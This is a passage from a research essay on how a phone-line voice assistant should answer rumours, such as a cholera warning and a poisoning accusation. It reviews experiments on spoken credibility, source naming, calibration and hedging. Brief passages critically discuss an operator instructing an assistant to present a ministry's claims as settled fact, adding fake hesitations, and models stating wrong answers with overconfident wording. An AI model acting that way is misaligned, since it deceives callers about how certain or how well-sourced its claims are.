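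Thousands of people had witnessed the riot, while the story about the corpses concerned a secret crime by disliked outsiders. So whether anyone along the chain could have observed the event seems a better guide than any general view of rumours. The cholera warning falls somewhere in the middle, since neighbours can see that people are sick but not what is in the water. The poisoner story is weak unless somebody claims to have seen him.

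Ellis gives examples rather than a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how often pavement radio is accurate. He notes that a story travels far only if enough people find it interesting, and that pavement radio thrives on scandal about politicians. He also thinks it favours the more credible rumours over time. Both could be true, but the trader has to decide tonight, before less credible rumours have had much time to drop out.

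Gelfert (2021), in *Fake News, False Beliefs, and the Fallible Art of Knowledge Maintenance*, focuses on what he calls epistemic routines, people's regular habits of finding things out. He offers this focus as a middle path between telling individuals to check their sources and relying on technical fixes such as automated fact-checking. He thinks people are responsible for the routines they adopt, but also need to be able to see the predictable effects of those routines. Calling the assistant about every rumour could become such a routine. It would serve the trader well only if the trader knew that the assistant can't test water and often won't have local news.

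### When official denials are unreliable

After an attempted coup in Cameroon in April 1984, official accounts explained so little that rumours spread about its causes, the number of casualties and the hunt for those involved. That September, President Paul Biya told the nation by radio, "Truth comes from above; rumour comes from below." An assistant that accepts every official statement as final in effect follows the same rule. Ellis also mentions a 1983 official survey in Ghana which found that citizens were more inclined to believe rumour than official news, though he knew of it only through a private communication.

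How much a denial is worth depends on how often the same office would deny a rumour that was true. Suppose the trader has heard one note, so the probability is 9.5%, and the health office then denies the story. Again with invented numbers:

| The office's habits | Probability after a denial | Should the family still boil the water? |
|---|---|---|
| Denies 90% of false rumours and 5% of true ones | 0.6% | No |
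| Denies 90% of false rumours and 60% of true ones | 6.6% | Yes |
| Denies every rumour | 9.5% | Yes |

A denial from an untrustworthy office barely changes the case for boiling water, though people who suspect a cover-up may think it strengthens it. The denial would make the rumour more likely to be true only if the office denied true rumours more often than false ones. That could happen if officials ignore silly stories and deny only the damaging ones, but an assistant would need evidence of this habit before relying on it.

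The assistant can help the caller weigh a denial by reporting who issued it, when, and what it was based on. "The health office tested the water this morning and found it clean" deserves much more weight than "the health office says there is no problem". If the basis is unclear, the assistant can look for someone with independent access to the facts, such as a nurse at the nearest clinic or an aid organisation that tests water. Several denials can also come from one source, as when a radio station and a district official both repeat the ministry's statement.

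An operator could record, by subject, which offices' statements later proved right. This would be slow and politically awkward, particularly for an operator who needs the government's permission to run a phone line. Callers may also be in danger. Ellis, writing in the 1980s, reported that many African governments were known to arrest people suspected of spreading rumours critical of them. Wherever that risk remains, an assistant shouldn't ask callers who told them something, and an operator should think hard about what the call records contain.

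### Six kinds of reply

An assistant could reply to either rumour in at least six ways. The table shows how each would do before anyone has tested the water, using the invented numbers above.

| Reply | "The borehole has cholera" | "That man poisoned the borehole" |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm it | Wrong about nine times in ten, and may send families to the river | Could get an innocent man killed |
| Deny it | Usually right, but families may stop boiling and one of the exceptions could be fatal | Might calm people, but the assistant has no evidence that rules it out |
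| Say it is unconfirmed and give safe interim advice | Protects the family whether or not it is true | Works if the advice protects both the water and the man |
| Ask where the caller heard it | Helps to separate a witness from a copy, but delays the advice | May show that nobody saw anything, but could expose the person who spoke |
| Refer the caller to a person | Good if the person answers the phone and can arrange a test | Good if both villages trust the person |
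| Decline to discuss it | Leaves the caller with only the rumour | Avoids spreading it, but does nothing to prevent an attack |

For the borehole, saying that the claim is unconfirmed and giving interim advice is clearly the best of the six options, and the assistant can add a referral. The advice should come first, in case the call ends early. The assistant might say: "Boil your water before drinking it tonight. I don't know whether the borehole has cholera, because I can't find any test of it. The health office can test it, and I can give you their number." That takes perhaps fifteen seconds to say. The assistant can then ask whether the person who told the caller had seen anyone sick. The answer could make the case more urgent for the health office, but it wouldn't change what the family should do tonight.

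The accusation needs different wording. "Unconfirmed" is accurate, but it may suggest that confirmation is coming, which is dangerous when the accusation names a man. The assistant could say: "I have no evidence that anyone poisoned the water, and sickness can get into a borehole without anyone putting it there. Please don't act against anybody. Ask for a test, and keep watch over the borehole if people are worried." This reply leaves out the man's name, so a caller who repeats it word for word does not repeat the accusation. If the caller says a crowd is gathering, the assistant should offer a referral before anything else.

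Confirming or denying the claim becomes the right reply once there is good evidence. If an assistant still called the claim unconfirmed after the office had published a reliable test, it would mislead people just as an early denial would. Declining to answer is harder to justify. The assistant should refuse to judge the man, but it can still help the caller.

### What OpenAI's published rules ask for

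AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and an operator who builds a phone line on a company's model starts from those rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a framework for how the models should behave, so the Spec is evidence of what the company intends, not of how a model would answer the trader.

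OpenAI's October 2025 rules are consistent with much of the reasoning above. The assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm. It should not mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding something that would change their understanding. When it lacks information, it should usually attempt an answer and ask its question alongside, which supports giving the advice about boiling before asking about the source. It should normally avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", so the trader would not hear the 9.5% figure.

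OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is hard to apply to the borehole because nobody can yet tell which answer is right. It also gives only an order, and to decide whether to guess or give no answer, an assistant needs to know how much worse a wrong answer would be, which H and B measure. The call also contains more than one question. "I don't know whether it's cholera, but boil the water" doesn't answer whether the claim is true, but it gives a confident, correct answer about what to do.

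In the document's closest example, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another, though neither company has confirmed this. OpenAI approves a reply that describes what reports suggest, offers possible reasons and adds that there is no official confirmation. It rejects replies that state the reasons as fact or dismiss everything as speculation. The approved reply works well for a takeover, but it would be a poor model for the poisoning story. "There are reports suggesting that he poisoned the borehole" would spread the accusation and make one voice note sound like several news reports. Official confirmation is also a doubtful standard in places where officials deny true stories.

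According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises covers both rumours known to be false and those still unresolved. The section on limits also applies, because a caller needs to know that the assistant cannot test water.

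Operators can change much of this. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, from root rules at the top through system, developer and user rules to guidelines at the bottom. The advice on expressing uncertainty is a guideline. Even the rule against lying is a user-level rule, so a developer, meaning the organisation that builds a service on the model, can override it with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its separate usage policies. A health ministry that ran a phone line could presumably tell the assistant to present the ministry's statements as settled fact, and callers might never learn of the instruction.

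Under the October 2025 rules on speech, replies should be conversational, fairly short and expressive in a way that suits the context. If the user asks a clear, single question, the assistant should typically answer it directly, without a follow-up question. An assistant could treat "Is it true about the borehole?" as such a question and never ask whether anyone had seen sick people. The same section covers accents, interruptions and microphone checks, but not how to name a source aloud or how a voice should sound when the evidence is weak.

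## Experiments on spoken answers and missing sources

When an assistant answers the market trader's question about the borehole, it may not mention its source, and the trader has no screen to check. In most of the experiments so far, people treated spoken answers like this less cautiously than written ones, although hardly any of those experiments involved people like the trader.

### The same answers, heard and read

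The most direct evidence comes from two online experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 participants, reported in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024). The researchers told participants about a new search engine or smart speaker. One group read six short answers laid out like search results, while the other heard a synthetic voice from Amazon's Alexa read the same answers aloud. The questions were about health, plain facts such as the number of bones in the body, and what to do in a particular situation. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Each answer cited a reputable source (an official body or public broadcaster), a less reputable one (such as a lifestyle magazine) or no source, chosen at random.

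Participants rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Listeners' ratings averaged 5.66 in the first experiment and 5.75 in the second, compared with 5.44 and 5.54 for readers. These differences are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

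The results for false answers are more worrying.

| Average rating | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Experiment 1, inaccurate answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Experiment 1, gap | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Experiment 2, inaccurate answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Experiment 2, gap | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The gap is a rough measure of discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Listeners' gap was about half as large as readers' in the first experiment and about two-thirds as large in the second. In the first experiment, speech made people believe the false answers more but did not change their ratings of the accurate ones. Reading offered little protection, since readers still rated the false answers above 5 out of 7.

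### Answers that name no source

In the first experiment, readers rated answers 5.65 with a reputable source, 5.30 with a less reputable one and 5.37 with none, so they seem to have treated a missing source almost like a less reputable one. Listeners rated the same three types of answer 5.80, 5.40 and 5.79, so they too marked answers down for a less reputable source, but not for a missing one.

In the second experiment, listeners again rated unsourced answers about as high as those with a reputable source (5.91 against 5.81), but this time readers did too (5.58 against 5.60). In the article's main test, the effect of the source no longer differed reliably between speech and text (p = .17, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six). The regression table does contain a significant term for unsourced speech (p = .006), but a term that strong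 should have made the main test significant too. The two figures therefore probably come from different analyses, and it seems safer to rely on the main test.

In both experiments, listeners did not rate an answer lower for lacking a source. Whether readers do is less certain. Writing for the general public in *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, Utz (2024) says that readers in both experiments treated unsourced information as if it came from an untrustworthy source, but the published averages show this only in the first.

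If the trader is like these listeners, "the borehole is clean" may carry as much weight with no source as it would with the health office's name attached. In the first experiment, a spoken answer scored 0.4 points lower when it named a poor source than when it named a good one, but no lower when it named none. An operator with poor sources therefore has an incentive to leave them out. Audits have found that assistants in service often leave the source out.

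Gaiser defended a doctoral thesis on the subject in March 2026. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from IWM, the institute where she did the work, users like the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question the answers. She suggests interactive functions for checking an answer, but warns that they help only people who use them.

### Why a voice might be more convincing

Utz offers two explanations. A conversation makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and we don't usually ask other people for their sources. Speech is also harder to process, so listeners miss contradictions more easily. Utz's laboratory tested this with errors that people could detect without knowing the subject. One answer listed the common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of people do not have the typical symptoms. People found such answers significantly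 more credible when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them.

The first explanation has some support. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compares a voice assistant, ChatGPT-style text and static text. It reports that conversational form, as well as sound, raised credibility, and that a sense of social presence accounted for part of the effect. Participants only watched or listened to somebody else's supposed exchange with the system, so the effect might be stronger for a caller who asks a question and gets a reply.

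In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 American adults, aged 18 to 90, answers to 20 questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them out. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. Difficulty in following speech is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy ratings, because these participants could still read every word.

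But the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. So a caller could find an answer more accurate and still plan to check it. That plan is less useful to the trader, who may have nowhere to check.

Cohn and colleagues also varied whether an answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". People rated information about medicines as more accurate and less risky when the answer used "I", but the effect was reversed for information about careers. They recommend using a voice only when the model is probably right, and otherwise adding a source and audible signs of uncertainty. A phone line can't switch to text when the evidence is weak, so it would have to rely on the source and those signs.

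Not every experiment has found that speech is clearly more persuasive than text. In the doctoral dissertation *Source Credibility and Chatbots* (Schmidt, 2026), people often believed a chatbot's misinformation. The chatbot's apparent expertise and record of errors significantly affected how often they believed it, but the difference between speech and text was a trend that did not reach statistical significance.

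Speech may also affect how people weigh risks. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language modality influences risk perception*, ran three experiments with 984 people, who read about the advantages and disadvantages of various technologies or heard a person describe them. In the third, listeners rated new technologies such as vaccine strips as less risky than readers did (5.79 against 6.37 out of 9) and more beneficial (7.07 against 6.67). Listening rather than reading made no difference for familiar technologies such as pesticides and nuclear energy. The researchers attribute part of the effect to listeners having warmer feelings about the new technologies.

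A caller who has never used chlorine tablets might therefore think they are safer after hearing a description than after reading a leaflet, but feel the same about boiling water either way. This would be helpful as long as the caller also took in the correct dose. The experiments don't show that spoken warnings alarm people less, because every description included benefits as well as risks.

A voice's accent can also affect how accurate its answers seem. In an online experiment, 199 American students heard synthetic American and British voices read accurate and inaccurate answers. Students who seldom used voice assistants rated answers in a British accent about 4 points more accurate on a 100-point scale, while regular users showed no preference. Students rated accurate answers 12 points higher than inaccurate ones when the accent was American, but only 8 points higher when it was British.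 Earlier studies of human accents had mixed results, and several found no effect.

These students probably associated British English with education, and other listeners will have other associations. If the American result holds elsewhere, a capital-city accent that an operator thinks sounds authoritative could also make errors harder to notice. In a place like the Tana Delta, listeners might take an accent as a sign of which side the service was on.

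### Can listeners catch a wrong answer?

Ratings of credibility don't show whether people would act on a false answer. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring this in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They gave each participant a computer's answers to 40 factual questions, half of them answered wrongly, and asked them to accept or reject each answer. Participants earned a bonus of 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost the same amount for accepting a wrong one. Each of the seven conditions had 75 participants. Some got only the answer, others also got a percentage for the system's confidence, and the rest got the answer, that percentage, the title of a Wikipedia article and some evidence from it.

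| What people received | Correct decisions, heard | Correct decisions, read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Plus one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Plus a one-sentence summary by a person | 71.3% | not tested |
| Plus a whole paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Listeners who heard only the answer did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A sentence of evidence helped them considerably. Readers did best with a whole paragraph, but listeners did significantly worse with it than with one sentence. The single sentence and the summary took about 15 seconds to hear, and the paragraph took 30 to 40. Nearly 65% of those who heard the paragraph found it too long, while over 85% of those who read it thought the length was right. The summary gave more information than the single sentence in the same time,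 which the researchers think made it harder to follow. An assistant that puts the health office, the clinic and the weather into one sentence might have the same problem.

Even with the best spoken evidence, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% when they heard only the answer and the system's confidence. Plausible but irrelevant evidence caused 60 to 65% of the errors. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Anthony of Padua and cited a sentence about his birth and religious order. Many people accepted the answer, although the sentence didn't mention adoptive parents. Another 30 to 35% of the errors arose because the evidence shared words with the question.

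If a search returned the old report of cholera at another market, the report could mislead the trader in both ways, because it might come from a reputable source and would contain the words "cholera" and "market". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) discusses this problem in chatbots that give written answers. Because a single assistant may make the claim, name the authority and describe the evidence, the paper treats a source marker and evidence for the claim as separate things to evaluate. On a phone call, the assistant should say which borehole was tested and when, because those details would reveal a mismatch and "according to the health office" includes neither.

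González and colleagues also asked participants what the system could do better. In about half of their useful comments, people who had heard only the answer asked for the voice to change with the system's certainty. Experiments on tone of voice have tried this. People who had received evidence asked for more than one source in 20% to 45% of their comments. Some people wanted extra detail only when the system was unsure. In every condition with confidence or evidence, at least 80% of participants said the responses had helped them, but their actual performance differed, which an operator who asked callers only whether they liked the sources would have missed.

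### How far the results apply to the trader

All the experiments described so far used online participants in rich countries or American students, who could evidently read a questionnaire. The German participants were about 30 on average. Cohn and colleagues had a wide range of ages, but they too required experience with voice technology. Almost everyone listened to recordings in a quiet setting, without market noise or call charges.

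In one experiment in India, researchers showed 180 rural and urban participants a false story on WhatsApp as video, audio or text, according to The Brighter Side's *The power of video fake news in today’s society*. Mimikama's *Fake news as video* reports that 58% believed the video, 48% the audio and 33% the text. Gaiser and Utz note that the 15-point difference between audio and text was not statistically significant. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 60 people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven. The result is therefore compatible with a considerable effect of speech or with none. The experiment also concerned forwarded messages, whereas the trader is asking an assistant.

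People who get most of their news by ear might be better than German internet users at judging speech, since they have more practice. They may also have less experience of automated voices, and the American students who seldom used assistants trusted those voices less. But someone who has never heard an assistant make a mistake may not know that it can.

The experiments also used questions with settled answers, so whether added credibility was good depended on whether the answer was true. With an unresolved claim, listeners should remain unsure. If speech makes everything more believable, it could help persuade the trader that nobody has tested the water yet, but it could just as easily lead the trader to take a report of the rumour as confirmation. No participant in these experiments heard an assistant say that a claim was unconfirmed.

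### Ways to give a source aloud

Naming a source aloud need not take long. "The borehole is clean" has 4 words, and "The district health office tested this borehole at nine o'clock this morning and found it clean" has 16. From the extra 12 words, the caller learns who tested the water, which water it was and when they tested it. An assistant speaking 150 words a minute says those 12 words in 4.8 seconds. An operator who pays for the line would pay for 80 more minutes per thousand calls.

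None of these experiments compared different ways of giving a source aloud. The times in the table assume 150 words a minute, and the advantages and drawbacks are based mostly on reasoning.

| Method | Added time | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the source first | About 5 seconds | The caller knows how to take what follows | Delays urgent advice |
| Name the source last | About 5 seconds | The caller hears the advice sooner | The caller may hang up before hearing it |
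| Offer the source on request | About 4 seconds, plus 5 if the caller accepts | Spares people who don't want it | Reaches mainly those who already doubt the answer |
| Send a text message | About 3 seconds to announce | The caller can keep it and show it to others | Useless to someone who can't read, unless somebody helps |
| Play the original speaker | 10 seconds or more | The caller may recognise the voice | Needs a recent, genuine recording |

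When urgent advice has to come first, the source can follow in the next sentence, next to the claim it supports. González and colleagues tested a system that also gave the answer before the source and evidence, but they didn't try the reverse order, so their study shows only that answering first can work. When nothing is urgent, naming the source first seems reasonable because the caller can then judge the claim while hearing it.

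Asking "Do you want to know where this comes from?" takes 3.6 seconds, and naming the source takes 4.8 seconds. If a share q of callers accept the offer, it takes an average of 3.6 + 4.8q seconds, so it is faster than always naming the source only if q is below 25%. In that case, more than three-quarters of callers never hear the source. An operator could avoid repeating the question by telling callers once that they can press 1 at any time to hear the source.

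Research on written answers gives more reason to doubt that people would take up the offer. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that prompting people to verify an answer did not make them more likely to check it. They were more likely to check when they already doubted the answer, and less likely when it came with highly credible sources. Naming the health office could therefore stop callers from checking, which is harmless if the office really tested this borehole but dangerous if the assistant has misread the notice.

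Asking further questions may not help much either. In one study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions before settling on an answer. When ChatGPT was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases, and the follow-up questions did not improve accuracy. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that letting people ask more questions does not replace stating the source.

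A text message works on the trader's basic phone and preserves wording that the trader may not retain after hearing it once. A standard message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, enough for the name of the borehole, the result, the office and the date. But it leaves a record on a phone that other members of the family may use, which could be dangerous if the call was about an accusation or a story critical of the government, so the assistant should ask before sending one. A written source can also persuade people by staying in view. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four on-screen citation displays with a version that had no citations, and only a permanent sidebar made people agree more with the claims. The trader's neighbours might likewise give a text message more weight than its contents deserve.

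Playing a recording of the original speaker suits places where people judge news by who is telling it. A caller who knows the local health officer from the radio may learn more from ten seconds of that voice than from the officer's title. The operator should record the officer directly or get the recording from the office, never from a forwarded message, because software can now imitate a voice convincingly. The assistant should also say what day the recording was made, because "we tested the water this morning" will mislead anyone who hears it on Friday if the officer said it on Wednesday. It should not play the stranger's original warning, which would spread the rumour again in the voice that made it persuasive.

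All five methods require a source to give. While the borehole claim is unresolved, the assistant can only say where it looked, as in "I checked the health office's notices up to this morning and found no test of this borehole." It also has to be careful when it names sources for general advice. If it says, "According to the World Health Organization, cholera spreads through dirty water, so boil yours," the trader may tell the neighbours that the World Health Organization has found cholera. If it left out the organisation and said "boil your water" and "nobody has told me of a test", the answer would be less impressive but harder to misreport.

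### Languages that mark hearsay

An English speaker can leave out "people say", but in some languages the grammar can show how the speaker knows something, which linguists call evidentiality. In Turkish, *kuyuda kolera var* means that there is cholera in the well. *Kuyuda kolera varmış*, which is one syllable longer, means that there apparently is, and a speaker would use it to pass on what other people have said. The same ending can mean that the speaker has worked this out from signs, such as sick people near the well. The Quechua of Cusco, in Peru, is more specific and has one ending for statements that the speaker vouches for and another for reports from other people.

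An assistant that speaks such a language has to get these endings right. If it leaves the ending off when repeating the cholera rumour, it may seem to confirm it. If it adds one to a laboratory result, the result may sound like gossip. Errors can also arise before the assistant speaks. Speech recognition may miss a short ending in a noisy market, and translation into English for a web search may turn "there is said to be cholera" into "there is cholera". The assistant would then treat the rumour the trader asked about as a stated fact.

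In languages whose grammar leads people to mark hearsay each time they pass something on, the mark might survive retelling better than a phrase such as "according to the health office". That is worth testing, but the assistant would still need to name its source aloud. It has neither tested the borehole nor seen anyone sick, so everything it tells the trader about the water is hearsay. The same hearsay ending would be accurate for both the stranger's voice note and the health office's result, so the trader would need a named source to know which one the assistant was repeating.

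## Experiments on uncertainty expressed in speech

Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that the borehole water is clean, and the assistant tells the market trader it is "probably clean". The trader takes this to mean almost certainly clean, and tells the neighbours that it is clean. The neighbours are now surer than the evidence allows, though nobody has lied. Confidence can change at each of four steps: the model's estimate, the assistant's wording, the listener's interpretation and what the listener passes on. Researchers have usually studied these steps separately, and more often in writing than in speech.

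### Measuring calibration

An evaluator can judge calibration only over many answers, because any single rumour turns out either true or false. Suppose ten callers each ask about a different borehole. The assistant tells five of them that the water is "probably clean", meaning an 80% chance that it is clean, and the other five that it is "probably contaminated", meaning a 20% chance that it is clean. The health office then tests all ten boreholes. Suppose also that callers take "probably" to mean near certainty.

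| Reply | Stated chance of clean water | Replies | Found clean | Share clean | Chance as callers hear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably clean" | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 99% |
| "Probably contaminated" | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1% |

This is a reliability table. An assistant is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(the water is clean, given that the assistant states p) = p.

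That holds in both rows, though ten replies are far too few to establish it in practice, since one different test result would move a row's share by 20 points. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of replies that proved right, with each row weighted by its number of replies. Here the error is zero for what the assistant said and 19 points for what callers heard.

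The Brier score judges each reply separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of replies, pᵢ is the stated probability for reply i, and oᵢ is 1 if the water was clean and 0 if it was not. A lower score is better. Eight of the ten replies gave the correct outcome the higher probability, and each scores 0.2², or 0.04. The other two each score 0.8², or 0.64, which brings the average to 0.16. An assistant that said "fifty-fifty" every time would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of the boreholes were clean, but its replies would be useless and its Brier score would be worse, at 0.25.

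Using the probabilities callers heard worsens the score only from 0.16 to about 0.20, but the effect on decisions is much larger. With the earlier losses of 1 unit for boiling and 50 for drinking contaminated water, boiling is worthwhile above a 2% chance of contamination. "Probably clean" leaves a 20% chance, so all five families who hear it should keep boiling. If they take it to mean 99% clean, they will stop. Together they save 5 units by not boiling, and one family loses 50. The callers made a bad decision even though the assistant's wording matched the evidence, so an operator needs to measure how confident the assistant sounds to callers as well as the confidence it states.

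### From the model's confidence to its words

Researchers can only measure a language model's certainty indirectly. They can look at the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or let it hedge and estimate how confident the hedge sounds.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave figures below 25% on questions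 with four options, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. This supports OpenAI's advice that its models should normally avoid percentages.

When the researchers removed the answer options for some of the models, hedges were better calibrated than internal probabilities, but both were poor, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively. A phone call is closer to this condition, since callers don't offer four options. The models were small or medium-sized, though, and calibration improved with size, so the leading models may well do better.

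Being right as often as one claims differs from saying what one thinks. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured the second, which they call faithful calibration. They split each answer into separate assertions. For each one, they estimated the model's own confidence, c, from how many of 20 further answers supported it, and had another model rate how decisive the wording was, d. For an answer with N assertions,

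faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dₙ − cₙ|

Suppose an assistant says that cholera spreads through dirty water and that this borehole is clean. All 20 further answers support the first assertion, and its wording is fully decisive, so there is no gap. Only half support the second, but its wording scores 0.9 for decisiveness, so the gap is 0.4. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap, or 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. That score looks decent even though the assistant overstated the only point the trader had asked about.

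Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that the models' wording largely failed to match their confidence. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some methods of aligning confidence with accuracy made the match worse. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence improved it by up to 61%. Even a model whose wording matches its confidence perfectly can be wrong, because all 20 answers may agree if a search returns the same old report from another market every time.

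Some of the trouble lies in turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. For each prediction, the model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the exact figures instead of raw samples did not solve the problem. (The score also penalised models for leaving phrases unused, so a low score need not mean that a model contradicted itself.)

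The models did even worse when they had to describe how firm an estimate was. A 5% chance of contamination might come from tests of 500 similar boreholes or from somebody's guess. A caller should probably treat the two estimates differently, but the word "unlikely" could describe either.

An operator could have an ordinary program, rather than the model, choose each hedge from a short list that local listeners have already rated. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using earlier answers marked right or wrong, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. It improved calibration by up to 58%. However, AI models judged how confident the hedges sounded, so people might hear them differently.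 The system also needs marked answers, and a new phone line would have few about local rumours.

Wording a wrong answer confidently is the most dangerous failure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer exam questions and add an expression of confidence. When OpenAI's GPT-4o used a strong expression, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, from Meta's Llama family, was wrong in 49% of such cases, averaged over five languages. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. The exam questions also had known answers, and a model that answers them correctly may still have no basis for a strong statement about a current rumour, such as one about this week's water.

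### What listeners do with a spoken forecast

The experiment closest to the trader's problem is about icy roads. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, gave 218 Americans a fictional budget of $12,000 and asked them 12 times whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. By the same arithmetic as for boiling water, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 33%.

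Each participant got the forecasts in one of three forms: a labelled chart of the likely temperatures, the chart without labels plus a written paragraph, or the chart without labels plus a recording of that paragraph. The paragraph gave the most likely temperature, the range the temperature had a 50% chance of falling within, and the full range, with hedges such as "might be" and "could potentially". Each recording lasted about 30 seconds and used one of six synthetic voices.

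Listeners made fewer rational decisions than the other groups. They more often left the roads unsalted when frost was likely and salted them when it was not. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than people who read the same words (85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). They did not rate the forecast as significantly more trustworthy, so asking callers whether they trust the line might not reveal the problem.

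Memory is a plausible cause. The forecast contained five temperatures, most people played it only once, and just 12 wrote the numbers down. The trader would probably also struggle to follow an assistant that gave the most likely level of contamination, the middle range and the extremes. The results don't show whether a single spoken hedge misleads people, because the experiment didn't test one.

The researchers also looked at how the voices sounded, expecting people to be more confident after hearing a lower or faster voice. Earlier studies had found that low pitch sounds competent and authoritative and that fast speech sounds credible. Speed and pauses made no difference to decisions, confidence or trust. Pitch had a small effect in the opposite direction: a voice one standard deviation higher, relative to others of the same gender, raised confidence by about 2 points. The study used only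 six voices, which differed in other ways too, so something else about the higher voices could easily explain that result.

The experiment can't show whether pausing or slowing down on "probably" helps people notice it. The researchers slowed the hedges in every recording to 65% of normal speed, lowered their pitch by 5% and added a short delay. The voices therefore differed little in how they paused, and no participant heard a version without these changes. Participants also judged their confidence in their own decision to salt the road, rather than how sure the forecaster was.

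### Should a synthetic voice hesitate?

People say "uh" and "um" more often when they have trouble finding words or are introducing something difficult. An operator might therefore want the assistant to hesitate before a doubtful claim. Some participants in a study by González and colleagues asked for a voice that changed with the system's certainty, and they might welcome this. But hesitation might just make the assistant sound incompetent.

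An experiment in Ireland gives some reason to doubt this. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people take turns with a computer voice at naming pictures and picking them out on a grid. The voice was fluent for some participants and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for others. Before the game, the two groups expected about the same competence and dependability. Afterwards, ratings had fallen significantly for the fluent voice but not for the hesitant one. The hesitations did not make the voice seem more human.

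The analysis of the ratings covered only 56 people, and the stakes were low because the task only involved a drawing of a hammer or a bone. The voice was not reporting anything uncertain, so the result doesn't show whether listeners would take "um" as doubt about a claim. Preserving an impression of competence might even be a disadvantage, since the trader may believe the assistant's next sentence more if saying "um" makes it seem more dependable.

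An assistant's "um" could also deceive callers, which Jacka and colleagues did not test. A person's "um" usually comes from some difficulty in speaking, while the assistant's would come from an instruction to the speech program. This could be defensible if the program added it only when the evidence was weak. If an operator added hesitation throughout to make the voice sound more natural, it would mislead callers about how certain each statement is, and those who found out might reasonably feel tricked.

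Phone connections and slow software also produce gaps, so a caller can't tell a deliberate pause from a delay. For an urgent health question, it seems better to put the doubt into words and use the voice to make those words easy to hear. The assistant can pause briefly before "nobody has tested it" and say the phrase slowly, without an "um". It should also avoid reading "I found no test of this water" in the bright tone of an advertisement.

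### Hedges in different languages

The same hedge can mean different things to two people who share a language, and the differences between languages may be larger. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people in each of seven languages to read answers in which an AI model expressed varying degrees of confidence. For each answer, the readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to attach to it. The table gives the averages for four of the languages, across expressions ranging from very unsure to very sure.

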